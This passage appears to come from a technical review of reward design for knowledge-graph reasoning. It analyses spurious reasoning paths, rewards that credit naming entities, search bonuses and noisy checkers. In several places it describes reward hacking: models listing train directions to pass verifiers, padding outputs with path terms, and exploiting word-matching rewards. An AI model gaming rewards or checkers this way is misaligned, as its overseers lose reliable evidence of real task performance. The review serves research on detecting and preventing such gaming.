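Lv, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Is Multi-Hop Reasoning Really Explainable?*, labelled paths by hand and judged more than 60% of them unreasonable. In one case, a system correctly answered that the actor Chuck Connors died of natural causes, but its path went through Los Angeles, relying on where people were born and died. Most people die of natural causes, so a path through almost any city would probably have worked.

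They then built a larger test from Wikidata. Its roughly 16 million paths follow 96,019 distinct sequences of relations, which they treated as rules. Annotators rated sample paths for the 15,458 rules that a rule-finding program considered most reliable, giving 1 for reasonable, 0.5 for partly reasonable and 0 for unreasonable. A sample of 500 of these rules still averaged only 0.216. The best path-finding model scored 51.7% below the test's highest possible score. AnyBURL, a rule-finding program, beat these models on both accuracy and explanation quality. *SQUIRE* (2022) later used the same three-point scale on FB15k-237, and its paths scored higher than those of MINERVA and Lin and colleagues' system.

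One rule in the test infers that a film's cast includes the producer's spouse. It correctly places Julie Andrews in *Victor/Victoria*, which her husband Blake Edwards produced, but the annotators gave it 0. By contrast, the formula of Jiang and colleagues would give this path a spuriousness of 0, the best possible score, whenever a film has one producer, the producer has one spouse, and that spouse appears in the film.

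*Causal Question Answering with Reinforcement Learning* (Blübaum and Heindorf, 2024) examines paths in a setting where the explanation matters more. Its agent answers questions such as "Does pneumonia cause anemia?" by following paths through CauseNet, a graph of 197,806 causal claims extracted from the web. The agent earns a reward of 1 if its path ends at the effect and 0 otherwise. Blübaum and Heindorf took the agent's most probable path for each question and searched the web for evidence for or against it.

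| Source of the questions | Paths checked | Judged correct | Judged borderline | Judged wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | 114 | 60 (53%) | 31 (27%) | 23 (20%) |
| SemEval | 53 | 34 (64%) | 13 (25%) | 6 (11%) |

The totals, 114 and 53, equal the numbers of questions to which the agent correctly answered "yes", so all the wrong paths in the table seem to have led to right answers.

Reversed links, which go from an effect back to a cause, were responsible for 16 of the 23 wrong paths on MS MARCO and 2 of the 6 on SemEval. An agent that uses them might go from smoking to coughing, then from coughing back to flu, and conclude that smoking causes flu. Blübaum and Heindorf kept reversed links because they improved accuracy. For a version of the agent limited to two steps, removing them raised precision on SemEval from 94.3% to 100% but lowered accuracy from 76.9% to 74.0%.

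Errors in the graph add to the problem. A human check found that 96% of CauseNet's claims were correct. If errors are independent, about 12% of three-link paths (1 − 0.96³) contain at least one false claim.

### Choosing the route that fits the question

The same problem arises when language models answer questions in ordinary English, where the wording often specifies the route. *Reward on Path* (Gao, Lei and colleagues, 2026) discusses a question about the language spoken in the region where the newspaper *Khorshid* circulates. The intended path goes from the newspaper to its circulation area and then to the languages spoken there. A shortcut reaches the same answer by going straight to the newspaper's language. Another path goes from the circulation area to films about it and then to the language of those films. A question about the nationality of a person's sibling has a similar shortcut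 when the two share a nationality, because the policy can look up the person's nationality instead.

Their system trains a language model to write a sequence of relations. A program follows the sequence through Freebase, and GPT-4o answers the question from the results. A small separate model scores each sequence, and it learns to do so from the stored answers alone:

- All the paths that reach the same answer form a group. The scoring model has to give the group a high score as a whole, but it can give individual paths in the group low scores.
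- Each path incurs a penalty in proportion to the share of its endpoints that are not stored answers.
- The scoring model also reads the question, so it can learn from other examples that "circulated" usually goes with the circulation-area relation.

During GRPO, a path earns the score if it reaches a stored answer and 0 otherwise. Gao and colleagues used F1 to compare several versions of the training on WebQSP and the harder dataset CWQ.

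| Training | WebQSP | CWQ |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate all answer-reaching paths equally, then GRPO on the final answer | 77.8 | 59.5 |
| Imitate paths in proportion to their scores, no GRPO | 80.8 | 61.5 |
| The same, then GRPO on the final answer | 80.6 | 61.0 |
| The same, then GRPO on the scores (full method) | 81.9 | 62.8 |
| Full method, but the scoring model does not read the question | 62.6 | 46.8 |
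| GRPO on the scores, without imitation | 44.9 | 37.2 |

Once the model had learned from well-chosen paths, reinforcement learning on the final answer did not improve results further. Results for the full method on WebQSP varied by about 0.6 points between runs, so the differences of around one point are uncertain. The gap of 3 to 4 points between the full method and ordinary training on answers is more reliable.

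Stored answers alone often don't identify the intended path. For development questions where several paths reached an answer, Gao and colleagues chose the path whose endpoints best matched the stored answers. This was the path in the human annotators' query 75.9% of the time on WebQSP but only 21.3% on CWQ. The scoring model chose the annotators' path 88.3% of the time on WebQSP and 70.3% on CWQ, and GPT-4o chose it 83.3% and 59.7% of the time. These figures assume that the annotators' queries were right. Some of those queries are doubtful, since Zhang and colleagues found that only about half of the question-answer pairs they sampled from each dataset were sound.

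Choosing the shortest path does not solve this either. *Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs* examined questions whose answers require four links. On average, only 13% of the triples on the shortest paths were needed, and more than 72% of the needed triples lay on no shortest path. RoG, an earlier system, learned from shortest paths. When Gao and colleagues retrained it on the highest-scoring paths, its F1 rose from 67.0 to 72.4 on WebQSP and from 53.6 to 57.7 on CWQ.

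A path scorer trained on stored answers also inherits their gaps. When asked for Demeter's siblings, a version of the model trained without the scores wrote a path from Demeter to her parents and then to their children, which led to Hera, Poseidon, Hestia, Hades and Zeus. Gao and colleagues call this path spurious because the stored answer is only Zeus, but all five are her siblings in Greek mythology. If the question had been in the training set, four of the five correct endpoints would have counted against a sound path.

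A language model can also skip the graph and answer from memory. *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2026) gave GPT-4.1-mini the WebQSP questions without access to the graph, using two prompts. The model still reached F1 scores of 47.7 and 46.4. *SPARK* (2026) treats high accuracy but little overlap with the stored path as a sign that a model has bypassed the intended reasoning. Some developers reward that overlap directly, but a policy can exploit this path-alignment reward in other ways.

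### Programs that get the right result by luck

Programs that run against a fixed database have the same weakness. Guu and colleagues trained a model to turn English instructions into short programs that change a small database. In one setting, the database lists people in a row, with their positions, shirts and hats. The model earns a reward if its program produces the right final arrangement. One instruction is for the man in the yellow hat to move to the left of the woman in blue. The correct program finds him by his hat and her by her shirt. A spurious program moves whoever has a red shirt to position 1, which happens to give the same result.

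On average, at least 1,600 programs earned the reward for each training example, and almost all of them did not match the meaning of the instruction. On one training example, a standard training method gave 89% of the probability to a single spurious program, which picked out a person by position. In testing, the model trained this way identified people only by position, never by shirt or hat colour.

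Guu and colleagues added randomness to the search for programs and updated more equally towards all rewarded programs, which counteracts the 99-to-1 imbalance. With their method, the arrangement of people after five instructions was right 46.2% of the time, compared with 33.9% for REINFORCE. In another setting, where programs could refer to objects only by position, the method did no better than REINFORCE (37.1% against 37.3%).

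A database query can also return the right answer by luck. Suppose a database contains only Marie and Pierre Curie, and the question is who worked at the University of Paris. The correct query selects people by employer. A query that lists everyone returns the same two names, so it earns the full reward under the usual text-to-SQL rule, which compares results on a single database. If the database also contained Albert Einstein, listing everyone would also return his name and earn nothing. Running both queries on several databases with the same columns but different rows would expose many such accidental matches.

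### Listing labels instead of finding rules

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* used a similar idea to catch models that listed each train's direction instead of finding the rule that determines it. The ordinary check runs the model's answer on the original trains. The researchers added an *isomorphic* check, which changes the trains' names and keeps everything else the same. If train0 becomes t1, the rule that trains with a red car go east still works, but the statement that train0 goes east no longer applies to any train. The researchers count an answer as a shortcut if it passes the ordinary check but fails the isomorphic one.

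Each model attempted 1,000 problems, divided equally into four levels of difficulty.

| Model | Shortcuts, all problems | Shortcuts, hardest 250 | Hardest 250 truly solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 83 | 59 | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 368 | 184 | 3% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 13 | 7 | 2% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0 | 0 | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 1% |

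The models took shortcuts mostly on problems they could not solve properly. In some answers, they also made the list look like a rule, for example by defining an eastbound train as one that has car 0_1 or any of several other named cars.

The researchers could only presume that OpenAI's reasoning models had been trained against automatic checkers. Such training does not always lead to shortcuts, since Olmo 3 32B was trained this way and took none. Olmo 3.1 had the same kind of training for longer and did take shortcuts, which suggests that they can appear late in training.

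A controlled experiment gives stronger evidence that the checker is responsible. The researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 steps, using the ordinary check as the reward for one and the isomorphic check for the other. In the first copy, scores on both checks rose together until about step 250. The ordinary score then kept rising while the isomorphic score levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. In the second copy, the gap stayed close to zero.

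The isomorphic check catches only answers that depend on names. A policy that infers birthplaces from workplaces would pass it, because the inference works just as well after the people are renamed. To catch that shortcut, the test must include people whose birthplace and workplace differ, and the graph must record both correctly.

### Does the route matter if the answer is right?

A developer who needs only answers could object that the route doesn't matter. Several results above support this. Reversed links produced most of the wrong paths in CauseNet but improved accuracy, and R_min made paths more reasonable but lowered accuracy on three graphs. *Ground-Truth Subgraphs* also notes that a shortcut or parallel path can sometimes be valid reasoning.

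The objection holds only if a route that works on the training questions keeps working on later ones. Suppose 70% of the scientists in a training graph worked in the city where they were born, and a policy that tries to recall the birthplace is right 65% of the time. Training then favours answering with the city where the scientist worked, which gets an average reward of 0.70 instead of 0.65. If users later ask mostly about scientists who emigrated, and only 30% of the scientists they ask about worked in their birth city, that route's accuracy falls to 30%. Recalling the birthplace would still be right 65% of the time if emigrants' birthplaces are no harder to recall.

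A test set drawn at random from the same graph would not reveal this, because it would contain the same 70%. Results on new questions from the same graph are therefore limited evidence, and they are also mixed. Lin and colleagues separated test questions whose combination of entity and relation had appeared in training from those whose combination was new. If action dropout helps mainly by preventing shortcuts that fail to generalise, removing it should lower scores more on the new combinations. It did on Kinship, where the score fell by 27% on new combinations and 12% on familiar ones, but not on FB15k-237, where it fell by 10% on new combinations and 27% on familiar ones.

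Tests designed to break the shortcut expose these failures most clearly. A list that gives each train's direction by name is useless once the trains are renamed, however well it scored before. A model that identifies people only by position will fail when the same instruction describes someone standing elsewhere.

The objection also fails when users need the explanation. Blübaum and Heindorf want their agent's paths to help answer questions such as "How does pneumonia cause death?" An agent that gives a wrong path has answered such a question incorrectly, even if pneumonia does cause death.

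## Credit for naming the right things

A path-alignment reward is meant to favour sound reasoning, but its simplest form checks only whether the names in the stored chain appear in the model's reasoning. A model can therefore earn the reward by mentioning those names, even if what it says about them is wrong.

The January 2026 study by Kansal and Jha is worth examining in detail because it gives the full formula, compares several versions of the reward and reports large gains.

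### From a medical graph to a reward

Kansal and Jha make their training questions by following chains of one to three links through their UMLS graph and having a language model turn each chain into a four-option question. They first train the policy, Qwen3 14B, to imitate worked explanations by Gemini 2.5 Pro, then apply GRPO. They include the imitation stage because GRPO alone, which they tried on an 8-billion-parameter model, never did as well as imitation alone.

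The test set, ICD-Bench, has 3,675 questions from 15 disease categories. Its chains have two to five links, so the longest ones are longer than any in training.

During GRPO, an output earns 0.1 for the right option and −1 for a wrong one. It also earns a path reward:

R_path = min(1.2 · coverage + 0.3 · [at least two hits], 1.5)

Coverage is the share of the chain's names that appear in the reasoning. The term in square brackets is 1 if at least two of those names appear and 0 otherwise. Another factor reduces the path reward when the text is repetitive. A single match still earns some reward because the bracketed term is a bonus, although Kansal and Jha describe it as a constraint against trivial matches.

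The table shows the total reward for an output without repetition.

| Names from the chain in the reasoning | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | −1.0 |
| Half of them (at least two) | 1.0 | −0.1 |
| All | 1.6 | 0.5 |

### When a wrong answer earns more

A wrong answer that names everything in the chain receives a reward of 0.5, while a right answer that names nothing receives 0.1. Kansal and Jha generate two outputs per question. In a group of two, GRPO gives the output with the higher reward an advantage of +1 and the other −1, however small the gap. If these two answers formed a group, training would reinforce the wrong one and discourage the right one.

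Such reversals are probably rare, because the wrong answer's path reward has to be more than 1.1 higher than the right answer's. If the right answer names nothing, the wrong one needs coverage above two thirds. If both name at least two things, the gap in coverage has to exceed 92 percentage points, which is practically impossible with chains this short. The question often mentions part of the chain, so a right answer that discusses the patient at all will probably score a hit or two.

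Far more often, both answers in a group are right or both are wrong, so the names alone determine which output training reinforces. Suppose the model gets each training question right 76% of the time, which is about its test accuracy after imitation. Both answers are then right in 58% of groups and both wrong in 6%, so the names determine 64% of the updates. The share is higher if some questions are harder than others.

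When both answers are wrong, training reinforces the one that names more of the chain. A model can name parts of the chain in a wrong answer without any special trick. In Kansal and Jha's sample outputs, the model discusses all four options, so it can mention the contents of the right option while rejecting it.

This arithmetic shows that a wrong answer can outscore a right one, but not that the policy exploited this flaw. Showing exploitation would require counting how often wrong answers outscored right ones and checking whether such pairs became more common during training. Kansal and Jha report neither.

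### Names without relations

Coverage doesn't measure whether the reasoning relates the named entities correctly. Suppose a chain states that diabetes causes gastroparesis (the stomach empties too slowly) and metoclopramide treats gastroparesis. A model could write that gastroparesis causes diabetes and metoclopramide worsens gastroparesis. Both statements are wrong, but the model would still receive the full path reward of 1.5 because they contain all three names.

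The algorithm listing in Kansal and Jha's appendix describes a stricter procedure, where a program extracts triples from the reasoning and verifies them against the chain. The formula in the main text just compares two sets of words, and the set from the chain contains only the entities.

A chain can also include names that a good answer does not need. One ICD-Bench question is about a 17-year-old girl with Ewing's sarcoma, a bone cancer, who has trouble eating during chemotherapy. Her doctor is considering treatments to improve her nutrition and build muscle. The correct option is that she would need contraception because some anabolic steroids can cause birth defects. The stored chain runs from Ewing's sarcoma through brain neoplasms, the drug hydroxycarbamide and pregnancy to oxandrolone, an anabolic steroid.

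The trained model chose the right option without mentioning brain neoplasms or hydroxycarbamide, which are irrelevant here. Mentioning them would have increased its training reward. It also falsely described the 17-year-old as "not yet of childbearing age", which the training reward would not have penalized.

Other developers do score relations. *Lung-R1* gives a weight of 0.50 to the diagnosis, 0.25 to the share of claims that its graph supports, and 0.25 to whether the stated relations match the graph, including their direction. A wrong diagnosis with perfect marks for reasoning earns 0.50, the same as a right diagnosis with no marks for reasoning. A wrong diagnosis can never score higher than a right one, but when the two tie, the reward doesn't train the model to prefer the right one.

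### The evidence for the reward

The test results suggest that the model learned more than to recite names, since learning only to list medical terms would be unlikely to improve its answers. Compared with imitation alone, GRPO added almost eight points overall, 7.5 points on questions with four links, and 11.1 points on those with five, although neither length appeared in training. Accuracy rose from 48.93% to 56.75% on the questions rated hardest and improved in all 15 disease categories.

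Memorised chains don't seem to explain the gains either. Kansal and Jha looked for runs of triples that test questions shared with training questions. Only 1.0% of the test questions shared a full run of three, and accuracy on them was 78.4%, compared with 82.0% on questions that shared no triples.

The gains on long chains are hard to interpret because the number of links is probably a poor measure of how much reasoning a question needs. The model did best on five-link questions, at 89.33%, but longer chains should be harder if every link is a necessary step of reasoning. It solved the Ewing's sarcoma question, for example, while skipping part of the chain.

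In another test, Kansal and Jha shuffled the wrong options but left the right one where it was. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 83.62% to 82.45%, and the imitation-only model lost about as much. But because the right option kept its letter, a model that favoured certain letters would have passed. The test also checks only which option the model chose, so it cannot show whether the reasoning is sound. And because ICD-Bench comes from the same graph as the rewards, it shares the graph's errors.

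The two training stages differ in which parameters they change as well as in their rewards. The imitation stage used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest of the model alone, whereas GRPO changed all the parameters. When Kansal and Jha restricted GRPO to the added parameters of the 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 66.75%, below the 70.86% from imitation alone. Some of the gain may therefore depend on updating all the parameters.

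### How much the path reward adds

Kansal and Jha compared different rewards on the 8-billion-parameter model. Each GRPO run in the table followed the same imitation stage.

| Reward during GRPO | Accuracy on ICD-Bench |
|---|---|
| No GRPO, imitation only | 70.86% |
| Path only | 79.29% |
| Answer only (1 if right, 0 if wrong) | 79.46% |
| Answer only (0.1 if right, −1 if wrong) | 79.54% |
| Path and answer (1 or 0) | 68.03% |
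| Path and answer (0.1 or −1) | 82.20% |
| All four rewards they designed | 55.21% |

Rewarding only the answer produced 8.7 of the 11.3 points gained by the best version, and adding the path reward produced the remaining 2.7. The paper gives no such breakdown for the 14-billion-parameter model, so its gain of almost eight points can be attributed only to the GRPO stage as a whole, not to the path reward alone.

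The path-only run is the strongest evidence for the path reward. Its reward never depended on the chosen option, yet accuracy rose by 8.4 points, so in this experiment naming the right things did go along with choosing the right answers. Kansal and Jha conclude that the graph is enough to guide a model towards better reasoning. But the answer-only runs did equally well, so part of the improvement could come from something the runs shared, such as training all the parameters.

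The 68.03% run is puzzling because the results of the two combined rewards differ by 14 points. A right answer earns 1 more than a wrong one when the rewards are 1 and 0, and 1.1 more when they are 0.1 and −1. In groups of two, only the order of the rewards matters, so the updates would differ only if the wrong answer's path reward was higher by between 1 and 1.1, which should almost never happen.

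Either the runs differed in some other way, or results vary widely between runs. If they vary that much, the path reward's extra 2.7 points could be chance. But the two answer-only rewards, which are equivalent under GRPO, gave nearly identical results.

When Kansal and Jha skipped the imitation stage, adding the path reward to the answer reward lowered accuracy every time.

| GRPO questions, no imitation stage | Answer only | Answer and path |
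|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 69.36% | 67.51% |
| 10,000 | 67.56% | 64.24% |
| 24,660 | 70.18% | 68.41% |

With 10,000 questions, the model ended slightly below its untrained accuracy of 64.98%. This pattern would appear if the policy gained path reward at the expense of its answers, but also if the reward just distracted an unprepared model. Telling the two apart would require separate path and answer scores from training.

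Kansal and Jha use the term "reward hacking" mainly when discussing a different reward, which is meant to measure the quality of the model's thinking. Half of this reward depends on whether the reasoning is longer than 20 characters, 30% on words such as "first" and "therefore", and 20% on numbered lists. A model can earn the full reward without any medical knowledge, and they report that the reward often led to ineffective reasoning.

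The run that ended at 55.21% combined this reward with the path reward, the answer reward and a reward for using the same words as Gemini's explanation. The paper suggests that reward hacking or conflict between the rewards may have caused the collapse, but the drop in accuracy alone does not show which. If the model did exploit the thinking reward, the flaw was in a list of words, not in the graph.

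### Paying for the path only when the answer is right

Two later studies from Jha's group give the path reward only if the answer is right, a condition the group calls gating. Stephen and Jha (2026) introduced gating in May, in *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience*. They used language models to build a graph of 19,755 triples from a neuroscience textbook. Their reward is 1 for a right answer, plus up to 0.8 for its path, and −1 for a wrong one. In September, Fonseka and Jha (2026), in *Repair Before Reinforce*, added gating to the original reward amounts and used small graphs about diabetes and gastroparesis.

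| Output | Kansal and Jha | Stephen and Jha | Fonseka and Jha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, names everything | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Right, names nothing | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Wrong, names everything | 0.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Wrong, names nothing | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

With the gate, a wrong answer can no longer earn more than a right one, and all wrong answers earn the same reward whatever they name. Stephen and Jha describe the gate in their text but leave it out of their algorithm listing. In their case, the omission would not let a wrong answer earn more than a right one, because a right answer is worth 2 more and the path reward never exceeds 0.8.

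Naming still matters when every answer in the group is right. Stephen and Jha generate four outputs per question and train on chains of two links, which contain three names. Their path reward is

R_path = min(0.8 · coverage + 0.3 · [at least two hits], 0.8)

again with a reduction for repetition. Suppose all four answers are right, three of them mention at least two of the names and the fourth mentions only one. The first three earn 1.8 each and the fourth earns about 1.27. Their advantages are +0.58 and −1.73. If the fourth answer had been wrong, it would have received exactly the same −1.73. The purpose of the 0.8 limit is to keep the answer more important than the path, but dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences when all the answers are right.

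The limit also helps by removing the incentive to include every name, since an output that covers 62.5% of them already earns the full 0.8. By contrast, the limit of 1.5 in Kansal and Jha's formula equals the maximum sum of the other terms, so each extra name keeps increasing the reward.

Credit for naming matters more as the model becomes more accurate. Before GRPO, the models that Fonseka and Jha trained answered 96% to 98% of single-link questions correctly. They then trained some of the models further on the facts those models had missed, and removed faulty questions, until accuracy on the remaining questions reached 100%. Even at 96%, both answers in a group of two are correct about 92% of the time. About a quarter of the questions used for GRPO have a single link, and on these the reward mostly separates correct answers by how much they name.

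This did not visibly reduce accuracy. On questions with three to five links, GRPO added 1.3 to 3.3 points to the models that had received the extra training and 0.1 to 1.2 points to the others. But Fonseka and Jha did not train a comparison model on the answer alone, so it is unknown how much of these gains came from the path reward.

Stephen and Jha describe a common failure in which a policy pads its outputs, writing longer and longer text that mentions terms from the path along the way. To prevent it, they subtract up to 1 from the reward as an output approaches the maximum length. This discourages rambling, but a model can still add a short list of names without reaching the length at which the penalty starts.

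Gating also leaves the relations unchecked. When Stephen and Jha reviewed their model's mistakes, they found cases where it named the right entities but gave the wrong relation, such as describing a modulating effect as an inhibiting one. They attribute this to the graph, whose relation types "modulates", "regulates" and "inhibits" overlap in meaning. A reward based on names cannot correct these errors, but it may not have caused them either, since Stephen and Jha did not count them or compare them with the model's errors before GRPO.

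Stephen and Jha's main example of reasoning based on the graph shows how hard it is to judge a path by eye. The question describes mice with certain spinal and brainstem neurons switched off. Stephen and Jha say the model's reasoning follows the stored chain from local interneurons through the cerebellum to voluntary movement. The reasoning they print reaches the right answer but doesn't mention interneurons or the cerebellum.

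### Synonyms and stray words

Even a reward that only counts names can miss a correct one that is worded differently. Khatwani, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Brittleness and Promise*, trained models to complete and judge paths in a UMLS graph. In one case, the model answered "Hyperkalemia" where the graph had "K excess". Both mean too much potassium, but the scoring program compared exact strings and counted the answer as wrong. It also rejected the relation "subset_includes_item" because the graph used "has_member", which the researchers consider equivalent.

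A program that matches single words creates false positives as well. The path in the potassium example is:

Elevated k → Chronic kidney disease (smq) → K excess

It contains seven different words: elevated, k, chronic, kidney, disease, smq and excess. Suppose the formula used by Kansal and Jha counted each word separately.

| Sentence in the reasoning | Words matched | Path reward |
|---|---|---|
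| "Chronic kidney disease has caused hyperkalemia." | 3 of 7 | 0.81 |
| "Elevated stress and excess weight worsen chronic disease." | 4 of 7 | 0.99 |

The second sentence has nothing to do with potassium or kidneys, but it gets a higher reward. A policy could raise its reward further by writing "K excess" and "smq", graph labels that a doctor would be unlikely to use in an explanation.

Matching concepts instead of words would in principle solve the synonym problem, because UMLS gives synonyms a shared identifier. But it requires an entity linker, and the one that Tanna and Jindal tested missed a third of the medical terms in a text. If it missed terms at random, it would find all four names in a perfect explanation only about 20% of the time. In a group of two equally good explanations, its misses could determine which one gets +1 and which gets −1.

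A linker that always recognises one phrase and always misses its synonym causes a bigger problem than one that misses at random, because the policy can learn to use the recognised phrase. Khatwani and colleagues recommend checking for equivalent concepts and relations. This would credit synonyms more fairly, but a reward that counts only names would still credit a false statement about the right concepts.

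### Rewards for each search

Some systems reward a model for consulting the graph at all. For n searches, *KG-Hopper* pays

R_search = min(0.5n, 0.8)

One search earns a reward of 0.5, and two or more earn 0.8, regardless of what they return. The model could therefore earn the full 0.8 by looking up the same irrelevant entity twice. The limit is meant to discourage needless searches, and a third search does add no reward.

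The rest of the reward is 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for the correct format and up to 1 for the quality of the reasoning, as judged by another language model. The correct format includes a search, so a model that answers correctly from memory also loses the format reward and earns 1 plus its reasoning score. A model that makes two useless searches and answers wrongly earns 1.3 plus its reasoning score, which is a higher total unless the judge rates its reasoning at least 0.3 lower. However, a right answer after two searches earns 2.3 plus its reasoning score, so once some outputs in the group achieve this, they get the strongest reinforcement.

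Removing the search bonus made little difference. Scores on each of eight test sets changed by less than one point, and one improved. The model had learned to search from 500 worked examples before reinforcement learning began. The number of searches rose during training, which *KG-Hopper* interprets as a sign of more complex reasoning. The bonus could have contributed to a rise from one search to two, but not to any further increase.

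### Rewards for the disease named

RLKGF, the method that Yan and colleagues built for medical dialogue, uses a graph that links each disease to the symptoms it causes. It scores every candidate disease in two ways:

- A simulated walker starts at a symptom, follows links at random and sometimes jumps back to the start. The score depends on how often it reaches the disease.
- A small neural network turns each disease and symptom into a vector, using information from its neighbours in the graph. The score depends on how similar the disease's vector is to those of the symptoms.

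The reward is a weighted average of the two scores for the disease that the model names. Nothing else in the response affects it, so a model that names the highest-scoring disease gets the same reward whether its explanation is careful or absurd. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the feedback mainly concerns entities.

The disease with the highest graph score is also often the wrong diagnosis. Yan and colleagues measured how often it was correct, which gives the accuracy of a policy that always maximises this reward.

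| Test set | Graph's top choice | Qwen2.5-3B before training | Qwen2.5-3B after RLKGF |
|---|---|---|---|
| GMD | 79.1% | 63.6% | 71.1% |
| DXY | 82.5% | 45.3% | 73.1% |
| MZ | 68.5% | 37.9% | 62.7% |
| MED-D | 80.5% | 35.5% | 38.0% |

A policy that fully maximised the reward would misdiagnose 17% to 32% of patients. The trained model is still less accurate than the graph, so it can improve by matching the graph's diagnoses more often, and the results show no sign of exploitation. If a model were already more accurate than the graph, the reward would favour the graph's mistakes over the model's correct diagnoses.

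Missing links make the reward worse. Yan and colleagues repeated the DXY test with a graph that contained only 53% of the links between diseases and symptoms, and diagnostic accuracy was 52%. Accuracy was 25% for childhood diarrhea, which had a third of its links, and 89% for allergic rhinitis, which had 62.5%. A poorly documented disease is harder for the random walker to reach, so the model earns less for naming it even when the patient has it. Pneumonia had 55% of its links but an accuracy of only 29%, so coverage was not the only factor.

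### Does skill with paths improve diagnosis?

If rewarding paths teaches medical reasoning, a model that gets better at paths should also get better at diagnosing patients. Khatwani and colleagues tested this with 27,535 training examples from 326 intensive-care notes. They counted a path as valid if it led from a finding in the note to one of the patient's recorded diagnoses within two links. This labelling checks only the endpoint, so spurious paths could count as valid.

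In the main task, Qwen2.5-7B had to pick the one valid path out of ten. It scored 19.34 before training, 52.93 after imitation and 85.03 after GRPO with a reward of 1 for the right choice. The scores measure how much the wording of the model's output overlaps with the reference, on a scale up to 100. When the trained model wrote diagnoses for new patient notes, it scored 12.98 against physicians' diagnoses, compared with 21.10 for the untrained model.

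Imitation alone already seems to have taught the model the format of the task more than the medicine. After training on groups of ten paths, its score for choosing between two paths fell from 78.78 to 33.98, although two paths should be easier. A model that had learned what makes a path medically relevant should have been able to do both tasks.

The results for other models and tests were mixed. Qwen3-8B improved at diagnosis, from 5.73 to as much as 19.47, but it started so low that it may mainly have learned how to present its answers. On multiple-choice medical exam questions, the best path-trained versions beat the untrained models by about 1 point for Qwen2.5-7B and by more than 12 for Qwen3-8B and Gemma-7B. Gemma-7B would have gained more from training on the exam questions themselves.

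The drop in Qwen2.5-7B's diagnosis score does not prove exploitation, because intensive training on choosing paths can make a model worse at writing a list of diagnoses even if the reward is flawless. But the drop shows that a high score for judging paths is weak evidence of skill at diagnosis.

Kansal and Jha attribute the poor transfer to the lack of a curriculum that builds from single facts to longer chains, and say their own method overcomes this. However, ICD-Bench is an easier test of transfer because its questions come from the same graph as the training questions and offer four options, whereas Khatwani and colleagues asked for written diagnoses of real patients. Kansal and Jha did not test their model on such a task.

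## Which flaws training amplifies

Missing facts, wrong entries, spurious paths and credit for names all distort the reward, but the same amount of error can ruin one policy and leave another almost unharmed. The best evidence on why comes from experiments in which researchers added known errors to an accurate checker. These experiments used arithmetic, code and access rules rather than knowledge graphs, so applying their results to knowledge graphs is an inference.

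### Random errors

The simplest case is a checker that errs at random. One number, Youden's J, describes how informative it is:

J = true positive rate − false positive rate

The true positive rate is the share of correct outputs the checker accepts, and the false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs it accepts. J equals the factor 1 − a − b in the earlier formula for random errors. A perfect checker has J = 1, a checker that decides by coin toss has J = 0, and a checker that accepts wrong outputs more often than correct ones has a negative J.

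Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how J affects training with GRPO. On average, the advantage of a correct output exceeds that of a wrong one by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. In the simplest version of their model, with w for the share of outputs that are wrong and η for the step size,

rate of change of w = −η · (J/σ) · [w(1 − w)]²

Every factor on the right except J is positive or zero, so the sign of J determines the direction of change. Wrong outputs take over if J is negative and die out if it is positive, in which case a noisy checker only slows the process. If w is 1, nothing changes, because the policy never produces a correct output for training to reinforce. With a penalty for drifting from a reference model, training instead settles at an intermediate accuracy that depends on J, so noise can lower the final accuracy as well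 as slow training.

Rad and colleagues tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter model, without a drift penalty, to write Python programs. Their checker ran tests on each program and then flipped some of the verdicts at random. Before this training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems.

| J | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
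| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of change matches the prediction, but the runs stopped after two passes through the data, so they do not show that noisy training would eventually have caught up. At J = 0.3, accepting wrong programs did more harm than rejecting correct ones. Gupta and Joshi also report an exception to the theory. The model Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when researchers flipped the rewards for 30% of questions, even though J was still 0.4.

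A fixed knowledge base makes the same mistake every time, so J for a whole set of questions can be misleading. The toy graph wrongly lists Paris as Marie Curie's birthplace, so the checker rejects every correct answer to that question. If half of the policy's wrong answers are Paris, the checker accepts half of the wrong answers, and J for that question is −0.5. If the graph is right about the other 99 questions in a set of 100, J for the whole set is still close to 1.

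### Delay, plateau and collapse

Egashira and colleagues studied errors that depend on the output. Their task was to work out sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with different errors planted in the checker, and used a true checker to track real accuracy. They describe three kinds of harm:

- Delay: accuracy rises more slowly than with a true checker but ends at a similar level.
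- Plateau: accuracy rises and then stalls at a lower level.
- Collapse: accuracy eventually falls, sometimes to almost zero.

The table gives accuracy on new sums after training. The untrained models scored 20.6% (Qwen) and 16.2% (OLMo).

| Planted error | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
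| Rejects correct answers in a common formula format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

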